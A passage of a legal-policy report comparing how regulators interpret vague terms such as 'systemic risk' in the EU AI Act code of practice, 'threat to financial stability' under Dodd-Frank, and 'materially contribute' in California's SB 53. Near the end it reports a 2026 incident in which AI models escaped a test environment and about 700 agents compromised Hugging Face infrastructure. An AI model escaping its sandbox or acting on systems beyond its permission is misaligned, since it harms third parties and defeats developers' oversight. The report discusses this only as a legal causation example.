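Signatories no longer need to argue about whether these four risks are "specific" to advanced capabilities. They know which risks to test for, although other vague terms remain, such as "significantly" and "large-scale".

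To identify systemic risks beyond the four named ones, a signatory draws up a list of risks from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), studies the nature and sources of each, and decides which are systemic. The examples it must draw on include privacy, the environment, non-human welfare and concentration of power. To qualify, a risk needs three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in the Act's definition. In cases of doubt, signatories are to interpret the list in good faith in the light of that definition. So for these risks, the code refers companies back to the Act for the meaning of "systemic risk".

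This matters most for fundamental rights. The third draft listed them only among the risks for "potential consideration", Carey notes. Politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission with "great concern" that measures on fundamental rights and democracy were becoming voluntary, according to MLex. The final text is somewhat firmer, because signatories must consider these risks when they draw up the list, but each signatory still decides whether any of them is systemic. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named the code's four risks and added threats to fundamental rights. The announcement has no legal force, but a company that left fundamental rights out of its assessment would be unwise to ignore it.

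### How signatories set the acceptable level

The code leaves each signatory to decide how much risk is too much. Each signatory writes a safety framework that sorts systemic risks into "tiers". The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories must define tiers for the four specified risks, but may use other criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. The signatory then explains how it uses the tiers or other criteria to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate the model. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

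Suppose two companies have equally capable models. Company A sets its critical biological tier at models that let a biology graduate produce a known pathogen, while Company B sets its own at models that let someone with no training do so. Both companies' models can help the graduate but not the untrained person. A has reached its critical tier and has to add safeguards before release, while B may conclude that its risk is acceptable. Both companies can be following the code if their tiers are "appropriate" and well justified.

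The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which doesn't settle who is right when companies disagree. It ties "best practice" to the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available, and "state of the art" to research and technology beyond those methods. The standard therefore rises if the leading companies improve their methods. It could stay low if they all settle for the same weak test, though the AI Office could cite the state of the art to argue for a stronger one.

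The code was meant to explain a statute, but it has already needed interpretation itself. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code was published, the European Commission published a report on Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies the usual methods of legal interpretation to the commitment's wording, context and purpose. It concentrates on a measure that requires companies to allocate four kinds of responsibility, because that measure most needs clarification, and offers a detailed checklist.

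### Who signed, and what signing earns

Some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral, were among the first to sign the code (Kroet, 2025). Meta refused, saying that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was going in the wrong direction. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

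The list has since shrunk. An April 2026 copy from the European Commission had 28 names besides xAI. By September, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, after eight smaller organisations had dropped off and one had joined. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI remained on the list. Meta was still absent, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open models many European companies can download.

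Companies that sign the code get lighter oversight. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust from the Commission" (quoted by the law firm Skadden, 2025), and it has said that enforcement will focus on whether they adhere to the code. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies that don't sign have to report how they intend to comply. They can also expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

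A signatory may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Act reserves a legal presumption of conformity for companies that follow harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write. A court could still find that a signatory had missed a systemic risk despite following the code.

Lawyers at William Fry, an Irish firm, questioned how voluntary the arrangement was. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports their view that it created two tiers, protecting signatories during a grace period until August 2026 and leaving others exposed at once. Non-signatories were less exposed than this suggests, because the Commission could not fine any provider of a general-purpose model before that date. The difference in treatment could matter more now that the Commission can impose fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests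 for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Carey's argument

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, thinks the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty about general-purpose AI, meaning that it makes the uncertainty a stable part of the law instead of reducing it. The argument draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

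1. Law exists to stabilise expectations, so people should be able to foresee what it will require of them.
2. Nobody yet understands the risks of general-purpose models well enough to say precisely what the law should prevent.
3. The legislature used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for what it didn't know.
4. The tests for the category are compute and comparison with the leading models. Both look back at models that already exist, so the Commission will have to keep revising them.
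5. A category that needs constant revision postpones the real decision about what the law covers.
6. In the meantime, the companies that create the risks largely decide what counts as one, through the code and their own assessments.

Carey supports the second step with a case from fisheries. The EU regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape, and scientists later questioned whether taking the large fish did more damage to the stock. The case shows a law relying on science that then changed, but the mesh rule itself was clear. If anything, the case is an argument against writing a precise rule too early, which is the obvious alternative to leaving a term open.

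The fifth step is the weakest. A provider can determine from the current threshold whether it has duties, even though the Commission may change the number next year. In Kaplow's terms, the threshold is a rule about who is covered, and "systemic risk" is a standard for what they must look for. Carey applies Luhmann's complaint about "empty" formulas to both, but it fits the standard much better than the rule. Even the standard has some content, since the final code names four risks, whereas Carey's criticism of the code addresses its third draft.

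The sixth step has held up well. Carey predicted that companies would favour risks they can quantify and model technically, and the four specified risks are the ones for which signatories must have measurable capability tiers. Letting signatories use other criteria for other risks is sensible, since nobody knows how to measure the erosion of democratic debate, but it makes those risks easier to treat lightly.

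Carey also identifies a gap created by the Act's distinction between models, which are the trained components, and systems, which are the products people use. The duties on systemic risk fall on the model's provider, even though the harm would occur through a product. A company that builds a product on the model mostly has transparency duties, unless the product belongs to one of the Act's high-risk categories. The code closes only part of this gap, because signatories should consider the software into which others may build the model only as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Carey concedes that heavier duties downstream might overburden small companies.

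### Companies and the writing of their own duties

Many share Carey's worry about private actors. The companies supplied information for the first draft, commented on later ones and now set their own tiers. They also belong to a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works towards consistent application of the code. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

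The companies did not get everything they wanted. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reports that, after publication, the trade association CCIA Europe called the code still disproportionate. This is weak evidence that the drafters resisted industry, since a trade association will say that about most new duties. Better evidence is that independent experts wrote the code, and that it forbids signatories to release a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

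The main defence of the arrangement is that no regulator has the necessary knowledge by itself. The experts who led the drafting wrote in their statement that it was nobody's job at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier, and recommended enlarging its safety unit to 100 staff. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An office that short of staff can't write detailed tests for every new model, and the companies see each model's abilities months before anyone else does.

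But this is a reason for companies to supply the evidence, not to choose the acceptable level of risk. In aviation, American and European regulators treat a catastrophic failure in an airliner as tolerable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, and the manufacturer has to show that its design meets that figure. Regulators could choose a number because they had decades of accident records. No comparable record exists for AI-assisted pandemics, so a figure picked today would be close to a guess.

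The self-set tiers are defensible as a starting point if someone can overrule them. The AI Office receives each signatory's framework unredacted. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. If it ever rejected company B's biological tier as inappropriate, every signatory would learn more about what "acceptable" means from that decision than from the code. The experts also asked the Commission to review the code regularly, for example every two years, and to state that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had assumed while drafting that 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter, but some estimates put hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years.

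### The same phrase in the Digital Services Act

The EU had already used "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms. Both laws took the phrase from finance, where it means the danger that one failure brings down others. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their services. The Act doesn't define the term, as Carey notes, but it lists four groups of risks that an assessment must include: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, civic debate and public security; and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being, including gender-based violence. The AI Act defines the term but leaves the list to a voluntary code. A platform that ignores a listed risk therefore breaks the law, while an AI company that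 hasn't signed the code can dispute the list.

In 2025 the EU's General Court rejected challenges by Zalando and Amazon to their status as very large platforms. It accepted that online marketplaces can create the kinds of risk the legislature had in mind, for instance by spreading illegal products to a large part of the population. The platform version of systemic risk is therefore not confined to social media and political speech, but the court did not settle how serious a risk has to be to qualify.

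The Commission's investigations add more detail, although much of it is provisional. Christoph describes how the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. In July 2025 it preliminarily found that the shopping site Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of on its own marketplace. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll could harm users' well-being. Both findings indicate what a proper assessment looks like, and the one on Temu is relevant to any AI provider that copied its risk analysis from a competitor. Neither finding is final, and the companies can contest them.

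The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, where the duties are more concrete than those on systemic risk. The first case to end had involved TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission had objected that TikTok launched the rewards scheme without first assessing its risks, including addiction. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU, and in August 2024 the Commission made that commitment binding and closed the case without ruling on whether the risk was systemic. The AI Act has a similar procedure, so a case against a model provider could also end without such a ruling if the provider offers to change its model.

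## How Dodd-Frank's threat to financial stability was filled in

American financial regulators have been interpreting a phrase similar to "systemic risk" for sixteen years. After the 2008 crisis, Congress wanted closer supervision of companies that were not banks but could cause others to fail, as the insurer AIG nearly did. Congress could not list these companies in advance, because the next dangerous firm might be one nobody was watching. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore lets a council of regulators place a company under Federal Reserve supervision if "material financial distress" at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The Act does not define either phrase.

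### Factors without thresholds

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings together the federal financial regulators under the Treasury secretary. It needs a two-thirds vote, including the secretary's, to designate a company. The company must also be a "nonbank financial company", meaning at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from financial activities.

Congress was precise about which companies were eligible for designation but not about what made one a threat. It told the council to consider ten factors, including the company's leverage (its debt relative to its capital), its dealings with other large financial firms, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other agencies already regulate it. The statute gives none of these factors a threshold or a weight, and the council may also consider any other "risk-related" factor it finds appropriate. A designated company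 must follow Federal Reserve standards on matters such as capital and liquidity and plan for its own orderly failure.

### The 2012 guidance and its numerical screen

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) began by asking the public 15 questions in October 2010. Its first proposal, in January 2011, grouped the statutory factors into six categories. Commenters asked for more detail, so the council proposed fuller guidance in October 2011. It adopted the final version, *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012), 21 months after Dodd-Frank became law. Some commenters still found the guidance too uncertain. Others asked the council to wait until agencies had finished related rules, including the one on who counts as a financial company, but it refused.

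The guidance defined material financial distress as imminent danger of insolvency or default, and a threat to financial stability as an impairment of financial markets "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". The council listed three ways one company's trouble could spread: its creditors and trading partners could lose money, it could have to sell assets so quickly that prices fell, or it could stop providing a service that others could not easily replace.

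The council used a numerical screen to decide which companies to examine further. According to the accounting firm PwC, a company met the test only if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met one of five other thresholds. One was $30 billion in credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if the company defaults), and the others covered derivative liabilities, total debt, leverage and short-term borrowing. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb reported in *FSOC Poised to Begin Nonbank SIFI Designations Following Release of Final Rule* that the council estimated fewer than 50 companies met the test.

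The screen let most companies stop worrying, but it didn't determine whether the rest were a threat. The thresholds also weren't a safe harbour, because the council reserved the right to examine companies below them.

### Four designations

In April 2012 the U.S. Treasury (2012) announced that the council would work to make its first designations that year. The first came in July 2013. The council designated four companies in all, and none is still designated.

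| Company | Designated | Released | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after the company had sold much of its business |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital's release is the easiest to explain, because the company had become much smaller and simpler. Prudential had more assets in 2018 than when the council designated it. By then the council had new members, and it applied the same statutory words to much the same kind of company and reached a different result.

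### MetLife v. FSOC

MetLife, the largest American life insurer, learned in July 2013 that the council was considering it for designation. Its representatives met the council's staff twelve times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. The council designated it in December 2014 by nine votes to one. MetLife then asked a federal district court, as the Act allowed, to review whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a test that normally favours the agency.

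In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Collyer (2016) rescinded the designation. She rejected MetLife's argument that its foreign business did not count towards the 85% test, but found that the council had abandoned two of its own interpretations without admitting it.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council's 2012 guidance set out six categories for evaluating a company. Three (size, links to other firms and how easily others could replace its services) were for estimating the damage that the company's distress would do. The other three (leverage, funding risks and existing regulation) were for assessing how vulnerable the company was to distress in the first place. But when the council evaluated MetLife, it assumed the company was in distress and used all six categories to estimate the damage.

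The other was the definition of a threat. The council had added up other firms' exposure to MetLife without estimating how much they would lose. For example, it said that investors holding $30.6 billion of securities backed by MetLife contracts could lose money, but not how much or whether the losses would damage the economy. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, on the ground that creditors who sold the collateral would push down asset prices. That could happen, but the council did not estimate how far prices would fall.

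Collyer also faulted the council for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had held that an agency deciding whether regulation was "appropriate and necessary" had to consider cost, and Collyer relied on the word "appropriate" in Dodd-Frank's final factor. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards MetLife would have to meet, so nobody could estimate their cost. But the council had counted the benefits of those unwritten standards, and it is hard to defend counting the benefits without the costs.

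The ruling on vulnerability is more debatable as policy. Section 113 concerns what would happen if a company were in distress, and distress is hard to predict. AIG still had a credit rating in the double-A range days before its rescue in 2008. But Collyer held the council to its published guidance, and accepted that it could change its interpretation if it acknowledged the change and gave good reasons. She did not hold that the Act itself required an estimate of how likely distress was. Her main ground did not depend on deference to the council's reading of the statute, so *Loper Bright* would probably not have changed it.

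The government appealed, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported it would, but dropped the appeal in January 2018 after a change of administration. No appeals court ruled on the questions, so other judges remain free to disagree with Collyer.

### Rewriting the guidance

The council responded to the case by changing its guidance, and then changed it back. The table compares the versions.

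| Version | What counts as a threat | Steps before designating a company |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Market impairment that would do "significant damage" to the economy | Assess vulnerability to distress, as Collyer read it |
| 2019 | Market impairment that would do "severe damage" to the economy | Try to deal with the risky activity through existing regulators; estimate the likelihood of distress; compare costs and benefits |
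| 2023 | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for economic activity | No commitment to the 2019 steps |
| 2026 proposal | "Severe damage", as in 2019 | The 2019 steps, plus a chance for the company or its regulators to fix the problem, generally within 180 days |

The council voted unanimously for the latest proposal on 25 March 2026, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). In FSOC's 2026 proposal, the council acknowledges that changing its approach may create more uncertainty for markets and counts this as a cost. It also asks the public which criteria or metrics would show that damage is "severe", the main word in its definition of the term Congress left open sixteen years earlier.

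The proposal would also widen the council's idea of what can endanger stability, by having it consider whether financial regulation is so burdensome that it holds back growth and thereby creates a potential risk. An administration that thought markets were under-regulated would be unlikely to keep that reading.

The council was still working on a final version in July, according to FSOC's meeting summary (2026). The 2023 guidance stays in place until the council adopts one.

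The effect of these changes is hard to measure because FSOC has designated no company since MetLife. American Banker calls the proposed bar "very high" in *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, but the lower bar of 2023 produced no designations either. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that no company had come up for designation. Other committees monitored risks during that time, so the lack of meetings does not show that FSOC ignored them. The auditors had also planned to assess whether the 2023 guidance was adequate, but decided not to because FSOC was about to replace it.

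"Threat to financial stability" therefore has several official definitions but almost no enforcement doctrine. A company can read the council's current interpretation of the phrase, but only four designations and one court ruling, all at least a decade old, show how the council would apply it.

### "Abusive" practices

Dodd-Frank also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and banned "unfair, deceptive, or abusive" practices in consumer finance. Federal consumer law had used "unfair" and "deceptive" for decades, but "abusive" was largely new. Under the Act, a practice is abusive if it "materially interferes" with a consumer's ability to understand a product's terms. It is also abusive if it takes "unreasonable advantage" of a consumer who does not understand the product, cannot protect their own interests, or reasonably relies on the company to act for them.

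The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has express power to write rules identifying abusive practices, but it mostly relied on individual cases. Its first director, Richard Cordray, told Congress in 2012 that the meaning of "abusive" would depend on the facts and circumstances. In 2015 a federal court in Indiana rejected the argument that the term was unconstitutionally vague in the bureau's case against the college operator ITT.

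In January 2020, under President Trump's appointee, the bureau published a policy statement on the term. The bureau said it would generally allege abuse only where the harm to consumers outweighed the benefits, and would avoid adding the charge to a claim of unfairness or deception based on the same facts. It would generally not seek penalties from companies that had tried in good faith to comply. The bureau rescinded the statement in March 2021, after President Biden took office, and issued a broader one in April 2023. There it explained that it need not prove substantial injury, and gave examples of abuse such as burying important terms in fine print. In May 2025, under a new Trump administration, the bureau withdrew the second statement along with dozens of other guidance documents.

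The statute did not change during this time. A lender that relied on the 2020 statement could predict the bureau's conduct well for about fourteen months. But the bureau generally has three years after discovering a violation to sue, and state attorneys general can also enforce the ban, so a change in the bureau's policy doesn't determine what a company can safely do.

The bureau's one major attempt to define abuse by regulation lasted longer, though only in part. Its 2017 rule on payday loans treated it as unfair and abusive to lend without reasonably checking that the borrower could repay. The bureau revoked that part in 2020, before lenders had to comply. It kept a second part, which generally barred lenders from trying to withdraw money from a borrower's account after two failed attempts. Litigation delayed compliance until March 2025, when the bureau announced that it would not prioritise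 enforcement. The two-attempt limit is much clearer than "unreasonable advantage", but its effect still depends on the bureau's willingness to enforce it.

### Missed deadlines

Dodd-Frank left much more than these two terms to regulators. The law firm Davis Polk counted about 390 rules that the Act required. Agencies had finished about 250 of them by July 2015, the Act's fifth anniversary. They missed most of the early deadlines, partly because several agencies had to agree on the same text and were writing so many rules at once.

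Some delays were short and produced a usable definition. The Act imposed duties on "swap dealers" but exempted firms that did only a "de minimis" (trivially small) amount of dealing, and it told regulators to define that amount. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rules in April 2012, nine months after the July 2011 deadline. For most swaps, the exemption at first covered firms dealing in up to $8 billion a year. That threshold was due to fall to $3 billion, but in 2018 the CFTC made the $8 billion threshold permanent. A firm can check its trading volume against the threshold without guessing what a court would consider trivial.

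Agencies did not finish defining some of the Act's other terms. The Act told six agencies to write rules by April 2011 against bonuses at financial firms that encourage "inappropriate risks" through "excessive" pay. The agencies proposed rules in 2011 and 2016, and some of them proposed another version in 2024, but they had not adopted a final rule by the end of that year.

Outsiders could at least sue to enforce a deadline. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to make oil, gas and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. After a court struck down the SEC's first rule, the campaign group Oxfam America sued over the delay in replacing it. In 2015 a federal judge ordered the SEC to set a schedule, and it adopted a new rule in 2016. Congress repealed that rule the next year, and the SEC adopted a third in 2020.

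### Which of these features the AI laws have

Dodd-Frank gave regulators express power to define some terms, such as "swap dealer" and abusive practices, but not "threat to the financial stability". For that term, the council relies on what it calls its inherent authority to explain how it will apply the Act. Similarly, the EU AI Act gives the Commission binding power over the compute threshold but not over the definition of "systemic risk". The state laws resemble Dodd-Frank without its rulemaking, except that New York has a general rulemaking power.

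The EU has done better on deadlines than American financial regulators. The AI Act required its code of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, and the code came out on 10 July, about ten weeks late. It was quicker partly because signing the code is voluntary, so the Commission didn't have to make a binding rule. California's annual deadline covers only recommendations on the "frontier" definitions, so meeting it every year would not clarify "materially contribute".

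The laws differ most in how companies can get court review. Before FSOC designates a company, the company is entitled to written notice, at least 30 days to submit material and a hearing. It can sue within 30 days of being designated, and FSOC must reconsider each designation every year. A provider whose model the Commission designates under the AI Act can also sue, and can ask for a reassessment after six months. Developers under the state laws have no such decision to challenge and will normally get a ruling on a disputed term only after the attorney general has sued them.

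Section 113 requires the council, not the company, to apply the vague term. An insurer cannot break the law by wrongly concluding that it poses no threat, since it has no extra duties until the council designates it. A lender, by contrast, must decide for itself whether a sales practice is abusive and may pay a penalty if it is wrong. A large frontier developer in California is in the lender's position when it assesses catastrophic risk. MetLife used the council's own guidance against it, but SB 53 does not require the attorney general to publish an interpretation that a developer could later use against the state.

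## "Materially contribute": how much an AI must add to a harm

SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" sets clear thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Its requirement that the developer's conduct "materially contribute" to the harm is the hardest part to apply, because a model will rarely be the only cause of a disaster.

Lawyers and policy analysts already paraphrase the requirement differently. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a note by the law firm Goodwin, refers to uses of a model that "could cause" the harm. That is stricter than the Act, since someone who lends a burglar a ladder contributes to the burglary, but few people would say that the lender caused it. *California’s SB 53*, an explainer by the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, is looser than the Act because it has "contribute to" without "materially".

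### "Material" in three places

The text that AGORA reproduces defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model "will materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. It excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it.

The first "material" is about the size of the risk. American securities law treats a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A court could borrow that idea and treat a risk as material if a sensible person would take it into account before releasing the model. Even a small probability could then qualify, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic is plainly important.

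Most of the difficulty lies in the second "material," which concerns the causal link between the developer's conduct and the harm. The exclusion for combined software seems only to repeat this requirement, but it implies that a model can be one cause of a harm without materially contributing to it. If every cause counted as a material contribution, the exclusion would never apply.

The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that coaches a human hacker will therefore usually fall outside the definition, however much it contributes. SB 1047, by contrast, would have covered a model "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

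### From "materially enabled" to "materially contribute"

SB 1047 addressed "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage "caused or materially enabled" by a model (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). To enable something is to make it possible, so the natural question was whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill, predicted that judges would ask this question.

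"Materially contribute" also appeared in SB 1047, but only in the exclusion for combined software. SB 53 moved the phrase into the main definition and dropped "enabled". The draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed earlier in 2025 already had the new wording, but set the threshold at 100 people instead of 50.

A court could infer that the legislature wanted a lower bar in SB 53 than in SB 1047, since people can contribute to things that would have happened anyway. A lower bar would also suit SB 53's lighter duties. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of enabling critical harm. But SB 1047 was vetoed, and courts learn less from the wording of a vetoed bill than from changes to the one that passed.

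The legislature's own analysis of SB 53 suggests a stricter test, under which an AI's contribution matters only to the extent that it exceeds what older tools already offered. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after his veto had advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) presents the definition of catastrophic risk as a response to that advice. It contrasts a search engine, which might direct someone to information about pathogens, with a frontier model, which can combine the information and guide the user through it.

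New York first tried to define the required contribution in its statute. Under a separate rule in the 2025 text, harm that a human inflicted using a model counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it, the human's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Mowshowitz's *RTFB: The RAISE Act* (2025), a blogger's close reading of the bill, concluded that a developer who met all these conditions must have made a serious mistake.

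The March 2026 amendments removed that clause along with the rest of the article. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) covers the few important ways the new version still differs from California's law. One difference concerns causation. Under the amended New York State Senate text, a large developer may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm, but the provision doesn't specify when that argument should succeed.

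The state might argue that New York deliberately abandoned the substantial-factor test, but that inference is weak because legislators replaced the whole article to match California and may not have considered this clause. Illinois then adopted a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine calls "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. A ruling in one state would not bind courts in the others, but their judges would probably read it closely.

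### Four readings a court could take

A court would naturally look to the tests in personal injury law, which has long dealt with harms that have several causes. Courts developed those tests to decide who pays for a past injury, so each needs some adjustment to apply to future risks.

The strictest test is but-for causation, under which a model contributes to an attack only if the attack would not have happened without it. After an attack, the evidence would be the attacker's skills, the other tools they had and whether they had failed before. Before an attack, a developer would compare what people can do with and without the model.

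California courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. The instruction normally also rules out conduct if the same harm would have happened without it, which brings the test closer to but-for causation. The main exception is when two causes were each enough to produce the harm alone. In a case about an AI model, the evidence would include which steps the model helped with and how hard they were.

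British law has the nearest match to SB 53's wording. In the House of Lords' *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker had developed a lung disease from breathing silica dust from hammers and grinders. His employer was not to blame for the hammer dust, but had failed to keep the grinders' extraction equipment clear. The worker could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust, but he won because Lord Reid held that any more than trivial contribution was material. Under that test, records showing that an attacker relied on an AI model for more than a trivial part of the work might be enough to show that the model materially contributed.

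Later House of Lords cases went further and accepted evidence of increased risk. In *Nicholson v Atlas Steel Foundry and Engineering Co Ltd* (1957), poor ventilation had kept a dust cloud intense for longer, which raised the danger to the workers, and the court went on to find a material contribution to the disease. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), a man who cleaned brick kilns developed dermatitis after his employer failed to provide showers. He won even though the doctors could say only that washing would have reduced his risk, not that it would have prevented the disease. On this reading, it would be enough to have evidence that a developer's model raises the chance of an attack, such as a trial in which people with the model did better than people without it.

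California's Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning for asbestos cases in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997). It allowed cancer patients to prove causation by showing that a company's asbestos was a substantial factor in their total exposure, and therefore in their risk. They did not have to identify the fibres that made them ill, because medical science could not do so. A judge might see a similar limit on what anyone can know about the other help available to an attacker.

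The British cases do not bind an American judge, and lawyers in the countries that follow them still disagree about what they mean. Foster (2023), in *'Material contribution' should be seen as an example of the 'but for' test*, calls the phrase one of the most contested in the private law of causation. His argument would bring the looser reading closer to the strict one. Bailey, in *‘Material contribution’ after Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board*, reviews how a later court applied the principle to inseparable causes that build up together. The phrase is therefore a poor choice for a state legislature that wants to avoid a dispute about causation.

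The choice of reading changes the size of the risk a developer reports. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty weapons attack is 10 in 100,000 without a model and 13 in 100,000 with it, that the model never prevents an attack, and that 60% of the attackers would use it for something more than trivial. On the but-for reading, the model's risk is the extra 3 in 100,000. On the *Bonnington* reading, it is the risk of any attack with more than trivial use of the model, or 7.8 in 100,000. The developer would still have to decide whether either figure is "material".

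### Three hard cases

**A model repeats public information to an attacker.** Simple repetition does not count under any reading, because SB 53 excludes information that the public can already get elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". Without that exclusion, the readings would disagree. If the attacker could easily have found the information elsewhere, the model's contribution would fail the but-for test but might still count as material on the *Bonnington* reading.

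The dispute then is over what "substantially similar form" means. A model might combine public facts scattered across 200 papers into one clear answer that was not itself public. The Assembly committee's comparison with search engines suggests that such an answer should count. SB 1047's exclusion instead depended on whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the information elsewhere. SB 53 has no such condition, so a developer could argue that a paper few people can follow is still public.

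The source must also be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't defend itself by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. This fits poorly with a pure but-for reading, under which that would be a strong defence.

Suppose a model cuts the time an expert needs to finish work on a weapon from nine months to six. Without the model, the police would have three more months to discover the plot, and the expert would have three more months in which to give up. If the chance of either happening is 5% a month, the model raises the plot's chance of lasting until the work is finished from 63% to 74%. The but-for test seems to fail because the expert would probably have finished anyway, but about 14% of the attacks that succeed with the model would have failed without it.

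After an attack, a court deciding whether the model was a but-for cause would ask whether that was more likely than not, and 14% is well short of 50%. A developer assessing risk before release has no such hurdle, because the 14% is part of the danger it is estimating. The same test can therefore find some risk beforehand and no contribution afterwards. (The state could reply that an attack in June does not kill the same people as one in September. Courts do treat hastening a death as causing it.)

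Under the substantial-factor test, the outcome here depends on whether a judge thinks saving the attacker time contributes to the harm or is only a convenience. Under the other two readings, the model's help would easily count as a material contribution, provided it was "expert-level".

**An agent acts alone on another company's infrastructure.** If one agent breaks in without human direction and does the damage, the model contributed under all four readings. The readings differ again when several models take part. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, some running on an unreleased internal model and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. The breach caused no physical damage, so it is useful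 here as an example of causation, not of scale.

Public data do not show whether the internal model exceeded SB 53's compute threshold. In a much more destructive attack of this kind, the main model might fall below the threshold while a second model exceeds it. Only the second would be a frontier model, so whether the definition is met would depend on what that model added. If the first model would have succeeded alone, the second fails the but-for test. The second would still pass the substantial-factor test if it could also have succeeded alone, and the *Bonnington* test if its share was more than trivial.

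The table sets out the answers.

| Reading | Repeats public information | Saves an expert three months of nine | Agent acts alone | Two models, either sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Excluded | Probably not, once an attack has happened | Yes | No |
| Substantial factor | Excluded | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| More than minimal | Excluded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
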